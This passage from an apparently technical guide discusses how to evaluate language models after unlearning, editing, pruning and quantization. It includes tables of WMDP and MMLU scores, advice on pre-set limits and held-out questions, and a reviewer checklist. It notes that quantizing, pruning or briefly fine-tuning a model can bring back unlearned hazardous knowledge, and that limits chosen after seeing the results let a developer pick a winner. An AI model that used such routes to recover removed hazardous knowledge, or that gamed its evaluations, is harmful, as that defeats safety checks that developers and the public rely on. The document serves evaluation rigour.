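| Wanda → MEMIT → RMU | Fails on WMDP | Fails on WMDP |
| MEMIT → Wanda → RMU | **Passes, MMLU 54.63** | Passes, MMLU 54.27 |
| MEMIT → RMU → Wanda | Passes, MMLU 54.17 | **Passes, MMLU 54.61** |
| RMU → Wanda → MEMIT | Passes, MMLU 53.87 | Fails on edit success |
| RMU → MEMIT → Wanda | Passes, MMLU 54.32 | Fails on edit success |

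The order that Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend fails on both models, though only narrowly on the base model. Its WMDP score there, 30.77%, exceeds the limit by about 25 of 3,260 questions, which is within one standard error.

The two winning orders also lead their runners-up on MMLU by only about 0.3 points each, less than the half-point variation between repeated unlearning runs. It would be reasonable to treat these gaps as ties and compare the other scores. On the instruction-tuned model, MEMIT → Wanda → RMU then beats MEMIT → RMU → Wanda by 3 points on edit success and nearly 5 on generalization, so the same order would suit both models if a rerun confirms its scores.

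Other limits lead to other choices:

| Limits | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP ≤ 30%, edit success ≥ 90% | MEMIT → Wanda → RMU | MEMIT → RMU → Wanda |
| The same, plus generalization ≥ 85% | MEMIT → Wanda → RMU | MEMIT → Wanda → RMU |
| WMDP ≤ 32%, edit success ≥ 90% | Wanda → RMU → MEMIT | MEMIT → RMU → Wanda |
| WMDP ≤ 32%, edit success ≥ 85% | Wanda → RMU → MEMIT | Wanda → RMU → MEMIT |
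| WMDP ≤ 30%, edit success ≥ 95% | MEMIT → Wanda → RMU | None |
| WMDP ≤ 27%, edit success ≥ 90% | None | MEMIT → Wanda → RMU |

Two extra points on WMDP are enough to make the recommended order the winner on the base model. A developer who sets the limits after seeing the scores can therefore pick the winner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guards against this in its guidance on planned changes to medical devices that use AI. In the December 2024 edition, the FDA recommends that manufacturers define acceptance criteria in advance and commit to dropping any change that misses them. They may test again if the cause of the failure turns out to lie outside the planned change. (The current edition is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).)

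Noise can also change which order the developer chooses. The no-change checks suggested that MEMIT's edit success can be off by about five points, so an order needs to score 95% to safely meet a limit of 90%. The two orders that start with MEMIT still pass on the base model, but no order passes on the instruction-tuned model. If the error can also go the other way, RMU → Wanda → MEMIT, at 86%, might be above the limit. That leaves three undecided orders on the instruction-tuned model, and the developer should repeat all three before choosing. With a standard deviation of three points between runs, a measured 91.5% gives roughly a 70% chance that the true value is above 90%, and 94.6% gives about a 94% chance.

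As with tuning, the developer needs one set of questions for choosing an order and another for reporting its scores. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls failing to separate the two one of the most common and consequential mistakes in adjusting a test to a model. The network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final result, as a starting point.

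That split suits someone who adjusts prompts over many rounds, but it leaves too few questions for the final test when the choice is among six orders. With 20% to 30% of the WMDP questions, the standard error is 1.4 to 1.8 points, so a model with a true score of 28% could easily score above 30% on the test. An even split lowers the standard error to about 1.1 points. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb.

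### When other people compress the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights doesn't control what happens to them. One user may quantize them to 4 bits with AWQ and another may prune them. The developer can prepare by listing the likely formats, converting the model to each, running the same tests on all and reporting the worst result.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues' results for pairs show how much this can matter. The table gives WMDP scores for two unlearned models in six formats.

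| Format | RMU | GD |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, as released | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| SparseGPT, 45% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Wanda, 45% | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| **Worst** | **0.29** | **0.46** |

At 16 bits, the GD model looks slightly safer than the RMU model. In the worst format, it is far less safe. An average over the six formats would give GD 0.30 and hide the problem. (The quantized GD runs may have started from a different GD model, but the pruned ones are enough to reverse the ranking.)

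For hazardous knowledge, every likely format should meet the limit, because a person looking for that knowledge can choose the format in which the most of it returns. Edit success and utility may not need to meet their limits in every format. If edits fail only in a 3-bit version, only the people who use that version are affected, and a clear warning may be enough.

The worst of several noisy scores tends to be too pessimistic. If six formats had the same true score and each measurement had a standard deviation of half a point, the worst measured score would average about 0.6 points above the true score. The developer can repeat the test on the worst-scoring format and publish both results.

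The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also mentions worst-case statistics as suitable for risk assessment, though it is discussing how to summarize scores in general, not compression formats. It warns that quantization, software bugs or a wrong chat template can degrade a model without any obvious sign in the average score, especially when evaluators run the model themselves. It proposes trying a few questions first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. This works well for a 4-bit copy only if the developer has published 4-bit scores.

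The tests for each format should include long written answers. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, describes tests of several open-weight models at different precisions. The compressed models still refused harmful requests and picked the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. But when answering open questions, they volunteered stereotypes 24% to 27% of the time, as scored by a judge model, and did so in all eight languages tested.

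This is weaker evidence against compression than it first appears, because the rate hardly differs between compression levels. Ferrara's article gives no rate for the uncompressed models, so a reader can't tell how much compression added. Ferrara also says the link between more compression and more bias is uncertain and depends on the judge. The result does show that a model can pass the short tests and still do badly on long answers.

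Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested and should state that version's precision. A precision label may not be enough to identify the version, because he found that such labels understated the actual compression by a factor of 3 to 14. A checksum of the tested file identifies it without relying on a label.

A model whose weights will be released openly also needs to be tested against fine-tuning, even if it passes in every compressed format, because someone could try to recover the unlearned knowledge. In Che and colleagues' tests, short fine-tuning undid most of RMU's effect.

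### Which version developers test

Developers' own reports differ in how close the tested model is to the released one. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that all evaluations used a "near-final release checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights). xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) states that the results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise noted. Testing the final checkpoint is better, since even a small last change could affect a refusal or an unlearned subject. But the outside evaluators who tested Grok 4.20's refusals used an early snapshot. A company can also serve one checkpoint at several precisions, so naming the checkpoint doesn't fully identify what users get.

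The weights are only part of the system. xAI, for example, serves Grok 4 Fast through its API with a fixed safety instruction and input filters. Evaluators would need to test with these safeguards both on and off to see their effect and what the weights can do without them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. For open weights, the tests with safeguards off matter most, because a user who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's filters.

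The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) treats evaluation as part of a model's entire life cycle, and its signatories recognize the importance of continuously assessing whether their risk mitigations work. As the network notes, an appendix to the code also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that test results should carry over to real use. On a natural reading, a developer who tests a model at 16 bits and serves it at 4 bits should have evidence that the results carry over.

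The US standards agency NIST wrote in its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". It asked for comments on a draft guide to automated testing by the end of March 2026.

### Is it enough to test the final model?

Users interact only with the final model, so a developer might reasonably test that and skip the intermediate ones. This is the right choice if there is time for only one round of tests. Testing the final model reveals any failure on the scores included, whichever step or combination of steps caused it. Testing only the intermediate models could miss damage from the last step.

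When the final model fails, its score alone doesn't show which stage caused the failure. On the instruction-tuned Llama, edit success after RMU → MEMIT → Wanda is 74.8%, and a developer who sees only that number might waste time retuning MEMIT. In the experiments on pairs, edit success after RMU → MEMIT was 89.4%, just under the 90% threshold. If both experiments produced much the same intermediate model, most of the loss occurred during pruning, so better MEMIT settings would probably not have been enough.

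Wanda → RMU → MEMIT fails on the same model for a different reason. Its WMDP score was already 31.8% before the edits and 31.5% after them, so MEMIT did not cause the failure. The developer should look for RMU settings that suit a pruned model.

Stage-by-stage testing has its own weakness, because small losses can add up. The base model's MMLU score falls from 62% to 57% after RMU, then to 55.6% after Wanda and 53.9% after MEMIT. A developer who accepts a loss of up to three points per step would approve the last two steps, although the final model is 8 points below the original. The FDA recommends tests after each modification and "in aggregate". These include comparing the new version with both the original device and the last modified version.

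Stage tests also can't show whether a step would have done the same damage on its own. The instruction-tuned model kept 93.9% of its edits after MEMIT → Wanda, so light pruning doesn't usually destroy them. The large loss after RMU → MEMIT may come from an interaction between all three steps or from a faulty run, and it would take further runs to tell which.

Testing after each step takes little extra work because a chain of three steps produces two intermediate models anyway. Saving both takes about 32 gigabytes for an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits. A developer short of computing time can test the original and final models first, and the saved ones only if something fails. Even if everything passes, the saved models are worth testing before the next update, because a score that has fallen at every step is likely to fall again.

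### A checklist for reviewers

1. **Released file.** Does the checksum of the tested model match the file or service that users will get, and does the report state its precision?
2. **Operations.** Does the log list every step in order, including any decompression, second round of pruning or second round of quantization?
3. **Limits.** Did the developer set them before seeing the scores? If not, try slightly stricter and looser limits and see whether the chosen order still wins.
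4. **Margins.** Is each score further from its limit than the difference between repeated runs? If not, ask for more runs of every order that is close to the limit, including those that just failed.
5. **Separate questions.** Did the developer choose the order on one set of questions and report the results on another?
6. **Utility.** Does each hazardous-knowledge score come with a measure of general ability and a sample of long written answers?
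7. **Other formats.** If people can download the weights, did the developer test the compressed versions they are likely to make, and report the worst score and its format?
8. **Safeguards.** Were filters and safety instructions on or off during the tests, and will users have the same setup?
9. **Recovery.** For open weights, how many steps of fine-tuning does it take to bring the unlearned knowledge back?
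10. **Stages.** Can the developer provide the scores after each step, compared with both the original model and the previous version?
11. **Suspicious values.** Do two different models have identical scores to two decimal places? Does a step improve something it has no way of improving? Ask for the saved models and individual answers before accepting either result.
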